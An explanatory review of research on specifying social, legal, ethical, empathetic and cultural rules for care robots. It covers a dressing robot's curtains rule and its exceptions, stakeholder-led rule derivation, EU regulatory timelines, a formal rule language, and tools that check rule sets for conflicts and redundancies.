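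Better sensors can create SLEEC problems. A camera that detects movement intrudes on privacy more than an infrared sensor does. Townsend and colleagues also note that if the dressing assistant used emotion recognition to detect distress, the EU's AI Act, then a proposal, might require it to inform the user. A capability the robot needs to follow one norm may therefore require a rule about another.

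Incentives probably contributed too, but the evidence is indirect and doesn't prove that anyone left out a rule about privacy because it wouldn't have earned them credit. Menghi and colleagues judged their work by how many requirements the patterns could express and whether robots completed their missions. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025), a research agenda, gives safety, adaptability and real-time performance as examples of the non-functional requirements that engineers must capture. Perera and colleagues found that about 81% of the 36 papers in the "Software Engineering in Society" conference track concerned human values, compared with about 11% of papers in one journal and 5% in another. Research on values could therefore be published, but it was concentrated in a small, separate track.

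### Earlier work on norms

Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had been putting norms into machines long before 2022. They built on machine ethics, which tries to make machines able to reason ethically, and on value-sensitive design, which brings moral values into the design of technology. Perera and colleagues note that researchers in technology design and human-computer interaction had studied values such as privacy and fairness for more than two decades.

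Dennis and Fisher reviewed the main systems that reasoned explicitly about ethics. They credited the first to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. The governor intercepts a proposed attack and checks the situation against prohibitions and obligations from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack would break any of these, the governor vetoes it. Otherwise it looks for a combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is likely to succeed with the least collateral damage.

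The group later adapted the governor to the care of people with Parkinson's disease. These patients often lose control of their facial muscles, so carers miss the expressions that normally guide a conversation, and their relationship can suffer. The adapted governor monitors patient and carer for signs of trouble, such as raised voices, and uses rules to decide when a robot should speak or gesture. This 2017 work was an attempt to program social and empathetic behaviour, five years before Townsend and colleagues' paper.

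Another system in the review, GenEth, learns from the judgements of professional ethicists. It scores two possible actions on several ethical features, such as privacy and patient safety, and subtracts one set of scores from the other. The differences place the pair in a region of an abstract space, and GenEth uses what it learned from the ethicists to determine which action is preferable in that region. For example, an action that is much worse for privacy might still be preferable if the alternative is slightly worse for the patient's safety. GenEth's developers also used it to control a simulated Nao robot, which could remind a patient to take medicine, notify an overseer or recharge itself. The ethical features included respect for the patient's autonomy.

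Researchers studying multi-agent systems, where several programs act independently in a shared environment, developed exact languages for norms. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) define a norm by five things: whether it is an obligation or a prohibition, the action that activates it, the action it requires or forbids, a time limit and the penalty for violating it. Their example is a program that helps people plan the response to an earthquake. One norm forbids building a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock, with a penalty of 5. Another requires water distribution to stop within two time units of detecting poison, with a penalty of 10.

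The planner adds up the values of the goals that a plan achieves and subtracts the penalties for the norms it violates. Setting up a camp for survivors has a value of 18, and violating the norm about shelters has a penalty of 5, so a plan that did only these two things would score 13. The planner would rank it above any plan that obeyed every norm but scored less than 13. An LTL formula allows no intermediate score, because a trace either satisfies it or does not.

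Even so, this language, though made for norms, suits the curtains rule less well than LTL does. Shams and colleagues let only actions activate a norm and give each prohibition a fixed duration. A designer could forbid dressing for ten minutes after somebody opens the curtains, but the prohibition would expire even if the curtains were still open. The designer needs a prohibition that lasts until the curtains close, which LTL's "until" operator expresses directly.

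Work on norms for software agents also had limited influence on engineering practice. In *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on agents that act for people online, for example by arranging a vaccination under two countries' rules. They concluded that norms, policies and preferences were not yet basic building blocks of web-based systems, and that industry was only beginning to adopt the programming tools developed for multi-agent systems.

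Townsend and colleagues' judgement is therefore fair if it refers to robots whose behaviour was formally specified and verified, but it would be wrong about all research on machines and norms. Dennis and colleagues had connected the two fields by 2015, but few others had. The connection was still weak four years after Townsend and colleagues wrote. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes ethical values as "weakly integrated" into the requirements process for systems that adapt as they run, though it doesn't provide a count either.

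### Coverage of the five categories

The five categories did not receive equal attention in work published before 2022:

| Category | Examples | Extent of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The consequence engine, Ethan, GenEth | Most, chiefly the avoidance of physical harm |
| Legal | Rules of the Air in Ethan, the law of war in the ethical governor | Some, where written rules already existed |
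| Social | Norms for software agents, the governor for Parkinson's care | Some, but mostly outside formally verified robots |
| Empathetic | The governor for Parkinson's care | Very little |
| Cultural | None in the works described here | Least |

Ethical concerns come first mainly because falls and collisions are easy to define and simulate. The severities in the consequence engine cover only these, so a robot could humiliate its user without raising an action's score. Legal concerns had the advantage of rules already written by lawmakers, although somebody still had to interpret them. Social concerns are harder to rank because social robotics was a large field, but Luckcuck and colleagues' short descriptions of formally verified robots show almost no sign of its influence.

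The order of the last two is less certain. The closest measure of cultural concerns is Perera and colleagues' category of tradition, which covers respect for the customs of one's culture or religion. They found no papers on it, but they looked only at four publications on general software, so some roboticists may have considered culture. Silva Junior and colleagues let engineers label a goal as empathetic or cultural, but they classify their main example, a patient's consent to health monitoring, as ethical, legal and social.

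Cultural rules are not necessarily harder to write. "Help the user put on religious vestments before prayers" has much the same form as the curtains rule, and a dressing robot already has most of the skills it needs. But an engineer who does not know that the user prays has no reason to include this rule.

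## Deriving rules from principles with the people affected

The simplest way to learn that a user prays, and wants help with vestments beforehand, is to ask the user or someone who knows them. Townsend and colleagues built their method for writing SLEEC rules around such conversations. The stakeholders they want to involve include users, carers, health practitioners, advocacy groups, lawyers, ethicists, community leaders and the robot's developers. This group does all the moral reasoning, working from general principles to instructions that one robot can follow in one setting.

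| Stage | Who does the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose principles | Stakeholders, drawing on ethics, law and custom | A list of principles that matter for this robot |
| 2. Find proxies and map them to capabilities | Roboticists list the capabilities, and stakeholders connect them to the principles | A map and a set of preliminary rules |
| 3. Identify concerns | Stakeholders and specialists | The principles that each rule might harm |
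| 4. Identify and resolve conflicts | Stakeholders and rule writers | A judgement about which principle matters more, and a defeater |
| 5. Label, assess impact and repeat | Stakeholders and rule writers | A labelled rule, with any new concerns going back to stage 3 |

The group takes one preliminary rule through stages 3 to 5, as many times as necessary, before it starts on the next.

### Choosing principles

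For stage 1, Townsend and colleagues begin with seven basic duties listed by the British philosopher W. D. Ross: keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, avoiding harm, doing good, improving oneself and justice. Each duty is a reason to act, but another may outweigh it in a particular case. Townsend and colleagues do not rank the duties, because they think the importance of each depends on the situation. The consequence engine of Dennis and colleagues instead applies the same order of precedence in every situation.

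Some philosophers think Ross's list is too long. A utilitarian, for example, would derive all seven duties from the duty to do good. Townsend and colleagues don't take a side in this dispute, because someone who reduces the list to one principle can still accept every duty on it. They prefer a long list because they want to miss as little as possible.

They also add principles from medical ethics, human rights law, professional codes, religious teaching and social custom. Laws supply only legal norms, but specialists, community groups and members of the public can suggest norms in all five SLEEC categories. For the dressing robot, the resulting list includes doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and privacy. Neither autonomy nor privacy is on Ross's list. The paper's main example is a conflict between the two, so a group that relied on Ross alone might have missed it.

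A group can also go wrong at this stage by copying a list of principles from an ethics guideline and stopping there. What a principle requires depends on the setting. Privacy, for example, means something different in a bedroom than in software that approves loans.

### Proxies and preliminary rules

In stage 2, the group chooses proxies for the principles. The example has six: the user's assent and instructions for autonomy, physical and psychological health for avoiding harm, and, for privacy, keeping the undressed user out of sight and protecting the user's data.

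The roboticists explain what the robot can do, and the group considers how each capability might help or harm each proxy. Voice recognition serves autonomy because it lets the user give instructions and assent. Health professionals connect the robot's own voice to psychological health because the robot can use it to reassure the user. From this map, the group writes preliminary rules such as these:

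- When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them.
- When the robot cannot find a garment, it informs the user.
- When the user is distressed and fully dressed, the robot calls support by video.

Townsend and colleagues take this step from the philosopher Henry Richardson, who asked how ethical norms "reach down to individual cases" and answered that people specify a norm by spelling out what it means in a particular setting. For example, "respect the user's privacy" might become "keep the curtains closed while the user is undressed". Specifying a norm takes judgement, since nobody could deduce the rule about curtains from the word "privacy" alone. Townsend and colleagues expect that people will sometimes revise the principle itself after trying to apply it.

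A robot can satisfy a proxy without upholding the principle behind it. A user who is tired of being asked may say yes to everything, so the robot has assent but the user has little autonomy. The robot may also lack a capability that a rule needs. For example, Calinescu and colleagues report that ALMI's mealtime reminder needed two further capabilities, checking whether the user was busy with something personal and postponing the reminder. They also find that engineers and people without technical training often misunderstand each other. People without technical training propose rules that no robot could follow, and engineers overlook the finer points of what the others want.

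### The first defeater

The curtains rule favours autonomy, because the robot does as the user says. In stage 3, the group asks which other principles the rule might undermine. Townsend and colleagues suggest using formal impact assessments for this, such as those for data protection, bias and human rights. In this case, the group can easily see without an assessment that the user may be undressed. Other concerns are less obvious, and the group will miss any that participants don't raise or find through an assessment.

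The concern becomes a conflict in stage 4, because the robot cannot both obey the user and protect the user's privacy. The group has to judge which principle matters more in this setting, which Townsend and colleagues call salience. They don't think this requires measuring autonomy and privacy on a common scale, since people often make reasonable choices between things they can't measure against each other. They judge privacy more salient while someone is getting dressed, so they add an exception to the rule, called a defeater. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells the user why.

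The logic behind defeaters comes largely from the philosopher John Horty. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when someone adds more facts. Horty works with defaults, rules that support a conclusion only until a stronger reason defeats them. For example, if the user asked for the curtains to be open, that is a reason to open them. If the user is also undressed, the conclusion no longer follows, although it is still true that the user asked.

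Townsend and colleagues mention a second way to defeat a rule, which is to break the connection between the reason and the conclusion. Suppose the robot heard "open the curtains" from the television. Nothing counts against opening the curtains, but the robot no longer has a reason to open them. When the user is undressed, their request is still a good reason, but privacy outweighs it. The difference matters to a rule writer because the robot should explain itself when it refuses a user's request, but not when it ignores speech from the television.

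### The second defeater

In stage 5, the group labels the new rule by category (here, ethical and social) and records whether it is good, bad or neutral for each principle. It can also grade an effect as high, moderate or low in severity. The first defeater is good for privacy, and for explainability because the robot gives a reason. It is bad for autonomy and for psychological health, since the refusal may badly upset the user. Townsend and colleagues grade that harm as high, so the group returns the rule to stage 3 and adds a second defeater, under which the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed.

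The finished rule produces these results when the user asks the robot to open the curtains. Townsend and colleagues assessed the effects for the undressed user, and the effects for the dressed user follow from their reasoning.

| User | Robot's response | Autonomy | Privacy | Psychological health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed, calm | Opens the curtains | Better | No effect | No effect |
| Dressed, highly distressed | Opens the curtains | Better | No effect | Better |
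| Undressed, calm | Keeps them closed and explains | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Undressed, highly distressed | Opens the curtains | Better | Worse | Better |

The robot therefore refuses only a user who is undressed and calm. This is odd because it refuses a polite request but grants one from someone who is very upset, so users could learn to shout to get their way. The privacy at stake is the user's own, and a competent adult who knows that the neighbours can see in may not mind. The robot could instead say "You aren't dressed. Shall I open them anyway?" This would use the assent proxy from stage 2 and would not depend on detecting distress. Asking would work less well for a user with dementia who does not understand the question, and refusing such a user is easier to defend. The example does not specify which kind of user the robot has.

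The refusal could also be worded better. The robot tells the user that the curtains "cannot be opened" while the user is undressed, which sounds like a mechanical fault. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) tested how people want robots to reject commands that are both improper and beyond the robot's abilities. Their results suggest that a robot should always give the normative reason, which here is that people outside could see the user.

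Another rule in the paper shows that the process lacks a step for comparing rules. This rule tells the robot to close the curtains when dressing the user, unless the home is on the third floor or above, where presumably nobody can see in. The open-the-curtains rule has no such exception. On the fifth floor, the robot may dress the user with the curtains open, but if they are closed and the undressed user calmly asks for light, it must refuse. On the ground floor, the robot opens the curtains for a highly distressed user, but must close them under the other rule when it starts dressing the user again. Because the five stages examine rules only one at a time, later researchers wrote the rules in a formal language that software can check for conflicts.

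### Why the exceptions never end

Townsend and colleagues mention a further exception that they did not add to the rule. At night with the lights off, nobody can see in, so the robot could open the curtains for an undressed user. Other exceptions are easy to think of, such as when the user is dressed but their partner is not. Each addition can raise new concerns, as the first defeater did.

Horty doubts that anyone could write a rule with all its exceptions, but the philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge think a principle can be complete if it contains a general clause that covers every relevant defeater. The curtains rule would then become, roughly, "open the curtains when asked, unless something relevant counts against it". Even if they are right about ethics, this doesn't help an engineer. The robot would have to recognise whatever counts against opening the curtains, so somebody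 would still have to list those things and decide when the list is long enough.

Townsend and colleagues propose stopping when it is reasonably obvious that refining the rule further would add nothing relevant, or when more work would not increase anyone's confidence in it. This is sensible but subjective. A group with similar lives may run out of concerns quickly and feel confident. The curtains rule arguably fails the test, since its authors had thought of another exception. A team could get better evidence by showing its finished rules to a second group and counting the new concerns that group raises. In 2026, Calinescu and colleagues still listed formal stopping criteria among the field's needs.

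### Laws and standards as sources of rules

Some norms are already written down, and the group can use them in stages 1 and 3. Binding laws differ from the other sources because stakeholders cannot override them. Stakeholders may decide that a user's distress should take priority over privacy, but not that the robot may ignore data protection law. Several of the laws and standards have changed since Townsend and colleagues wrote in 2022.

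| Source | What it could contribute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: transparency duties | Tell the user that the robot is using emotion recognition | In application since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk rules for emotion recognition | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Keep people safe around the moving arm | Applies from 20 January 2027, with requirements for high-risk AI due by 2 August 2028 |
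| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Collect only the personal data that the robot needs | In application, with amendments under negotiation in June 2026 |
| BS 8611:2023 | Look for ethical hazards throughout the robot's life | Voluntary British guidance |
| IEEE 7000-2021 | Follow a set process for raising ethical concerns during design | Voluntary international standard |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the later dates for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that manufacturers need were late. It did not postpone the duty to tell people about emotion recognition, which Townsend and colleagues had anticipated. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the only transparency duty to get extra time concerned AI-generated content, and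 only systems already on the market got that extra time. A care provider that uses the dressing robot's distress detector therefore now needs a rule about informing the user.

The robot's arm is treated differently, because the same regulation took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime and told the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a date set by a correction to the official text, according to the machine safety consultancy IBF Solutions. The new AI requirements may not apply until a year and a half later. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves protections uncertain. They give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a pedestrian and keeps no record that would show why.

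Until the new requirements exist, manufacturers may follow standards written for the AI Act. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers how companies manage quality. So a team designing a dressing robot today cannot copy AI safety rules for the robot's arm from a finished European text. General safety law for machines still applies, but the team must work out the rest with its stakeholders.

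Data protection law is more settled. The Digital Omnibus on AI left the GDPR almost untouched, and a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the EU's Council of ministers in June 2026. The latest compromise text had by then dropped three of the four main changes, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Townsend and colleagues derive a rule from data protection law, to collect only the minimum personal information, but it is closer to a principle because it specifies no trigger or action. A robot could follow a more specific rule, such as deleting the camera footage once the user is dressed.

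The two voluntary standards help more with the process than with the content of the rules. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), the British guide known as BS 8611, describes ethical hazards and ways to reduce their risks, so a group could use it as a prompt in stage 3. It replaced the 2016 edition that Townsend and colleagues cited, which BSI withdrew in March 2023. IEEE 7000 is a model process for dealing with ethical concerns during design that could run alongside the five stages.

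### Disagreement, distress and the choice of participants

Townsend and colleagues describe their work as a first attempt and a "proof of concept", and they set aside many questions about whether developers could use it in practice. They write that stakeholders chose the proxies and that health professionals made some of the connections, but they don't report how many people took part or how the discussions went. They also don't compare the resulting rules with those engineers would have written on their own. The example shows that someone can follow the five stages from start to finish, but not whether doing so leads to better rules.

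Stakeholders may disagree. For example, a user might think the robot should always open the curtains, while a carer thinks it should never do so when the user is undressed. Townsend and colleagues do not see this as a failure of the method. They argue that discussion shows where people agree, which clarifies the remaining dispute. Even if it also sharpens the dispute, they think a fair procedure gives the result some legitimacy. They also think leaving the question to a machine would not help, because people would then argue about whether the machine had any right to decide.

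These replies are reasonable, but when the user says "open the curtains", the robot must either open them or leave them closed. Townsend and colleagues rely on the group's considered judgement and do not specify a voting rule or say who has the final word. Their procedure also does little for a user who buys the robot years later and was never in the group. One alternative is to resolve conflicts according to each user's values. Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues, in *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, did this for apps that share personal data. Their model predicts which of two conflicting commitments a user would prefer to keep, based on how each one supports values such as privacy and safety. A dressing robot with a similar model might open the curtains for a user who cares more about sunlight than about the neighbours, though it would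 first have to learn those values.

The choice of participants affects the rules even when everyone agrees. Nurses may worry most about falls, lawyers about liability and users about being treated like children. Townsend and colleagues recommend a broad group that includes people whom technology often harms or ignores. They do not explain who should choose the group, or how to give someone with dementia a real say. Such involvement is at least partly possible. Calinescu and colleagues report that the ALMI team defined the robot's cooking and emergency tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

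The second defeater also requires the robot to recognise high distress. Townsend and colleagues suggest detecting it from speech and facial expressions, which would be unreliable for many people with Parkinson's disease. If the robot misses high distress, it refuses the distressed person's request and explains why. If it wrongly detects high distress, it exposes an undressed user to view, though the user had asked for the curtains to be open. The robot must also recognise whether the user is undressed, a capability missing from the published list of its components. "Undressed" needs a definition, because people disagree about whether someone in a vest and underpants counts, and the answer may depend on their culture.

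### Refusing medicine

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at how a group could settle a conflict. In its example, a care robot reminds a user to take medicine and the user refuses. Respect for autonomy favours accepting the refusal, but avoiding harm favours giving the medicine.

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues map the decision on a decision ladder, a diagram that psychologists use to study how people make decisions at work. On the way up, the robot notices that the medicine is due, tells the user, registers the refusal and checks how important the medicine is. At the top, somebody compares the options with the goals. On the way down, the robot carries out the chosen option. Robots can handle the lower parts of the ladder, where they respond to signals and follow rules. The top requires understanding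 the wider context, so the researchers give that part to people.

Despite the paper's title, those people do not make the choice while the robot is talking to the user. They make it in advance, as rules for four situations:

| Medicine the user refuses | Example | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and urgent | Asthma inhaler | Gives it and calls support within a minute |
| Critical but less urgent | Antibiotic | Gives it and calls support within two hours |
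| Not critical | Vitamin tablet | Accepts the refusal and counts it |
| Not critical, after ten refusals | Vitamin tablet | Calls support and resets the count |

The ladder makes it easier to see which facts determine the outcome, and so which ones the group should discuss. It also shows that the rules include no check on whether the user has the mental capacity to decide about treatment. In English law, an adult with that capacity may refuse treatment even if the refusal could be fatal, so a lawyer taking part in stage 3 of the 2022 method ought to raise this. The first two rules also do not specify how a robot would give an inhaler to someone who refuses it, and using force would be far worse than opening the curtains at the wrong time.

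Even this small example changed when it was coded. Under the written rule, the robot must wait two hours before giving a critical medicine of moderate or low urgency. The coded version allows it to act at any time within two hours, and only if the urgency is low. A medicine of moderate urgency falls under the one-minute rule instead.

To make the group's choices fairer, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues suggest a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls. Participants imagine that they don't know what position they will have in society, so a nurse has to consider that she might be the patient. The paper cites experiments by Weidinger and McKee in which people who reasoned this way were more likely to favour whoever was worst off. This may reduce selfishness, but a nurse who has never depended on a carer may still imagine the experience wrongly. The paper's discussion names doctors,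 nurses and carers as the stakeholders for this example, although an earlier passage includes patients. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues had not yet consulted any of these groups, and they propose interviews as the next step. They also acknowledge that their approach cannot guarantee finding every defeater.

### Cancelling the robot

In a later version of the process, which also covers checking the rules and the robot, Calinescu and colleagues consider whether a team should sometimes give up, a question the 2022 paper does not address. They would cancel the project if any stage fails and going back to an earlier one doesn't help. Stakeholders might fail to agree on the rules, or a rule might require a capability that is impossible or too expensive. A team might also remove so many objectionable capabilities that the robot is no longer useful. If users would not accept cameras in the bedroom,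 for example, the dressing robot could not follow the movement of their arms. Calinescu and colleagues regard cancellation as a positive outcome in these cases because it keeps a harmful robot out of people's homes and may reveal gaps in regulation or technology.

This settles what to do when stakeholders cannot agree, since the team does not have to build the robot. It also discourages the team from treating the process as paperwork for a decision it has already made. But cancelling favours those who object to the robot over a person who hoped to dress without waiting for a carer. Before cancelling, the team could check whether a robot with fewer functions would satisfy both sides. If they disagree only about the distress detector, for instance, the team could remove it and have the robot ask the user whether to open the curtains.

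## Writing the rules formally and testing them for conflicts and gaps

Rules written in English each need one exact meaning before software can compare them. Researchers at York therefore designed a small language for SLEEC rules with the help of lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines the language in full.

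### The rule language

A specification starts with a list of the robot's capabilities. These are events, such as a smoke alarm, and measures, such as whether the user assents. A measure can be true or false, a number, or a level on a scale such as low, medium and high. The rules follow, in this form:

when *event* and *condition* then *response* within *time* unless *condition* then *other response*

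Only the event and the first response are required. A writer can also add "otherwise" to say what happens after a missed deadline. For example, if the user abandons dressing, the robot has two minutes to agree on another attempt, and otherwise it calls support.

A response can be a prohibition, such as "not CallSupport within 4 minutes". The language requires a time limit on every prohibition, because a prohibition without one would disable the capability permanently. Some experts who tried the language had to rewrite their rules to meet this requirement. They also had to replace phrases such as "in a few minutes" with exact times.

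The experts preferred "unless" to a chain of if-then-else because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read. With shortened names, the curtains rule is:

when CurtainRequest then OpenCurtains within 60 seconds

unless undressed then Refuse within 30 seconds

unless distress > medium then OpenCurtains within 60 seconds

The robot reads the measures once, when the user makes a request. If a dressed user asks for the curtains to be open and starts undressing 20 seconds later, the rule still requires the robot to open them within the next 40 seconds. A writer could add a rule that forbids opening the curtains for five minutes after undressing starts, but it would conflict with the first rule.

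### Several exceptions in one rule

If several exceptions apply, the last one in the rule determines the response. If that exception has no response attached, the rule requires nothing. This is easy to get wrong, as one of the published rules for the dressing robot shows (again with shortened names):

when Fall then CallSupport within 1 minute unless not assents unless emergency

Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot needs the user's assent to call support, except in an emergency. But the rule's "unless emergency" clause specifies no response, so in an emergency the rule does not require a call, even if the user assents.

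Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, interpret a chain of exceptions differently. They count a later exception only if all the earlier ones also apply. The table shows what each reading requires after a fall.

| Situation | Intended | Last exception decides | Troquard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| User assents, no emergency | Call | Call | Call |
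| User does not assent, no emergency | No duty to call | No duty to call | No duty to call |
| User assents, emergency | Call | No duty to call | Call |
| User does not assent, emergency | Call | No duty to call | No duty to call |

Adding "then CallSupport within 1 minute" after "unless emergency" produces the intended result under both readings. A consistency check would not reveal the mistake in the original rule, because that rule doesn't contradict anything.

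### "Unless" in classical logic

Troquard and colleagues wanted to translate SLEEC rules into ordinary logic so that engineers could use existing software to reason about them. They first had to decide what "unless" means. Many people would take "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" to mean that the robot must not open them for an undressed user. But a speaker can add "and if the user is undressed, it depends on how distressed they are" without contradiction. Troquard and colleagues therefore follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, for whom "p unless q" means only "if not q, then p". The words "in which case" supply the other half:

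p unless q, in which case r = (¬q → p) ∧ (q → r)

For the curtains rule, let a mean that the user asks, d that the user is dressed and h that the user is highly distressed. Let o be an obligation to open the curtains, n an obligation not to open them and s an obligation to explain why. The rule becomes

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

A robot can give this formula and its sensor readings to a logic solver, which works out the robot's obligations. If the user asks while undressed and calm, n and s follow but o does not.

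The translation has no deadlines, and it treats o (open the curtains) and n (keep them closed) as unrelated statements. If one rule implied o and another implied n, the solver would accept both, even though the robot could not do both. An engineer has to add ¬(o ∧ n) to expose the conflict.

Troquard and colleagues also wrote the rule in two logic programming languages, Prolog and Answer Set Programming, where anything the program cannot establish counts as false. If the robot's camera fails, the program has no record that the user is dressed or distressed, so it treats the user as undressed and calm and keeps the curtains closed. Treating missing information as false may be reasonable for curtains, but it can be dangerous in other rules.

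Deciding whether an obligation follows from a set of rules is coNP-complete, even if every condition and obligation is a single variable or its negation. This means that no known method is fast for every set of rules. Troquard and colleagues found a fast method for sets in which every condition is a negated variable and every obligation is an unnegated one. It does not cover the curtains rule as written, because the user's request is an unnegated condition. The worst case is unlikely to matter much for one home robot, since Getir Yaman and colleagues expect a robot to have tens of rules rather than hundreds.

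### Checking rules in pairs

*Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023) introduced SLEECVAL, the first checker for the language. SLEECVAL translates each rule into a process in tock-CSP, the timed language that also defines the meaning of RoboChart diagrams. For each pair of rules that share an event, it runs the two processes in parallel, and the model checker FDR looks for a point where they get stuck.

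Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within three seconds of a request, and another forbids opening them if the user is undressed. FDR returns a trace with the request, a reading that the user is undressed, and three one-second tocks. The first rule does not allow a fourth tock until the curtains open, and the second forbids opening them, so nothing further can happen.

The check can report a conflict between two rules that a robot could follow together. Getir Yaman and colleagues give the example of a firefighting drone whose battery is running out near a person. One rule requires the drone to go home, and the other requires it to sound an alarm. The drone could do both, but the tool reports a conflict. This happens because each rule mentions both events, and in the translation a triggered rule blocks the other event until its own response occurs.

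SLEECVAL also finds redundant rules. "When dressing starts, finish dressing" adds nothing to "when dressing starts, finish dressing within two minutes", so a team can delete the first. *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) describes a later toolkit, SLEEC-TK, which includes these checks and can also compare a robot's design with the rules.

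### The fall and the smoke alarm

The conflict in ALMI's early rules involves a pair like this. With shortened names, the rules in the table that Calinescu and colleagues give are:

when SmokeAlarm then CallSupport within 2 minutes

when Fall then CallSupport within 4 minutes

unless not assents then not CallSupport within 4 minutes

The last two lines form one rule. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call, so the robot may not call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1, the robot must call by minute 3, when calling is still forbidden. The same conflict arises for any alarm up to two minutes after the fall. Calinescu and colleagues resolve it by shortening the ban to one minute.

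| Alarm sounds | Call due by | Permitted time with a 4-minute ban | Permitted time with a 1-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | Minute 2 | None | Minutes 1 to 2 |
| Minute 1 | Minute 3 | None | Minutes 1 to 3 |
| Minute 2 | Minute 4 | None | Minutes 2 to 4 |
| Minute 3 | Minute 5 | Minutes 4 to 5 | Minutes 3 to 5 |

These figures use the four-minute ban in the paper's table of rules. The paper's text gives the ban as three minutes and describes a conflict if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. That condition does not fit a ban of either length.

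The shorter ban does not help if the alarm sounds before the fall. Suppose the alarm sounds at 0:00 and the robot has not yet called when the user falls at 1:30 and refuses help. The call is due by 2:00, but the ban lasts until 2:30. A robot that calls as soon as it hears an alarm would avoid this, but the rules allow two minutes. A further exception could lift the ban if the smoke alarm is already sounding when the user falls. The team would still need the shorter ban for alarms that come after the fall, because the robot reads its measures only at the moment of the fall.

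Calinescu and colleagues also propose that the robot's software give the smoke alarm priority while the robot operates. This would settle both cases, but the written rules don't include the priority, so a tool that checks only those rules will still report the conflict.

Shortening the ban also allows the robot to call support after one minute, even if the user is conscious and still refusing. The stakeholders might accept this, but they should consider the user's autonomy when they decide, and not just whether the change removes an error message.

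### Checking the whole set

Some defects involve more than two rules, or something that no rule covers. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) therefore translates the whole set of rules into a form of first-order logic, which can describe all events and when they happen. For example, one rule is that the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is undressed. In logic, this becomes: for every request at a time t, if the user is not undressed at t, the curtains open at some time between t and t + 30.

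Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, uses a solver to find out whether certain traces can exist:

| Defect | What the solver looks for | Defect if |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict (a rule that can never apply without a violation) | A trace that obeys every rule and triggers this one | None exists |
| Situational conflict (a rule that clashes with others in some circumstances) | A lawful history that triggers the rule and leaves no lawful way to continue | One exists |
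| Redundancy | A trace that obeys all the other rules but breaks this one | None exists |
| Over-restriction | A trace that obeys every rule and includes a desired behaviour | None exists |
| Insufficiency | A trace that obeys every rule and includes an unwanted behaviour | One exists |

Checking rules only in pairs would miss some redundancies. Suppose a second rule requires the robot to signal immediately when a user who is not undressed asks for the curtains to be opened, and a third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. Together, they make the 30-minute rule redundant, though neither does so alone. If the third rule allowed 40 minutes, the 30-minute rule would no longer be redundant.

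For the last two checks in the table, people have to supply the desired and unwanted behaviours. For example, they might want the robot to stay with a user for at least 30 minutes after a fall. If one rule requires it to call support within 10 minutes of the fall, and another requires it to leave within 15 minutes of the call, it must leave by 25 minutes after the fall. The two rules are compatible, but the set is too restrictive because it rules out the 30-minute stay.

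Rules are often insufficient because of the word "unless". The rule "open the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed" does not forbid the robot from opening them when the user is undressed. If a team lists that as an unwanted behaviour, the solver will return a trace in which the robot does it. But the team must describe the behaviour correctly. The paper's printed example of a privacy concern instead describes a harmless request from a user who is not undressed.

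ALMI's problem with unconscious users, who cannot assent to a call, was a case of over-restriction. The desired behaviour is that the robot calls support within four minutes of their fall, but the original rule forbids this and does not require a call afterwards. Calinescu and colleagues changed the exception so that it applies only if the user does not assent *and* is responsive:

| User on the floor | Original rule | Revised rule |
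|---|---|---|
| Assents | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Responds but does not assent | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Does not respond | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

LEGOS-SLEEC checks for situational conflicts in which other rules forbid a required response throughout the time allowed for it. Feng and colleagues leave out "transitive" conflicts, in which no rule blocks the response directly, so rules that pass the check could still contain one.

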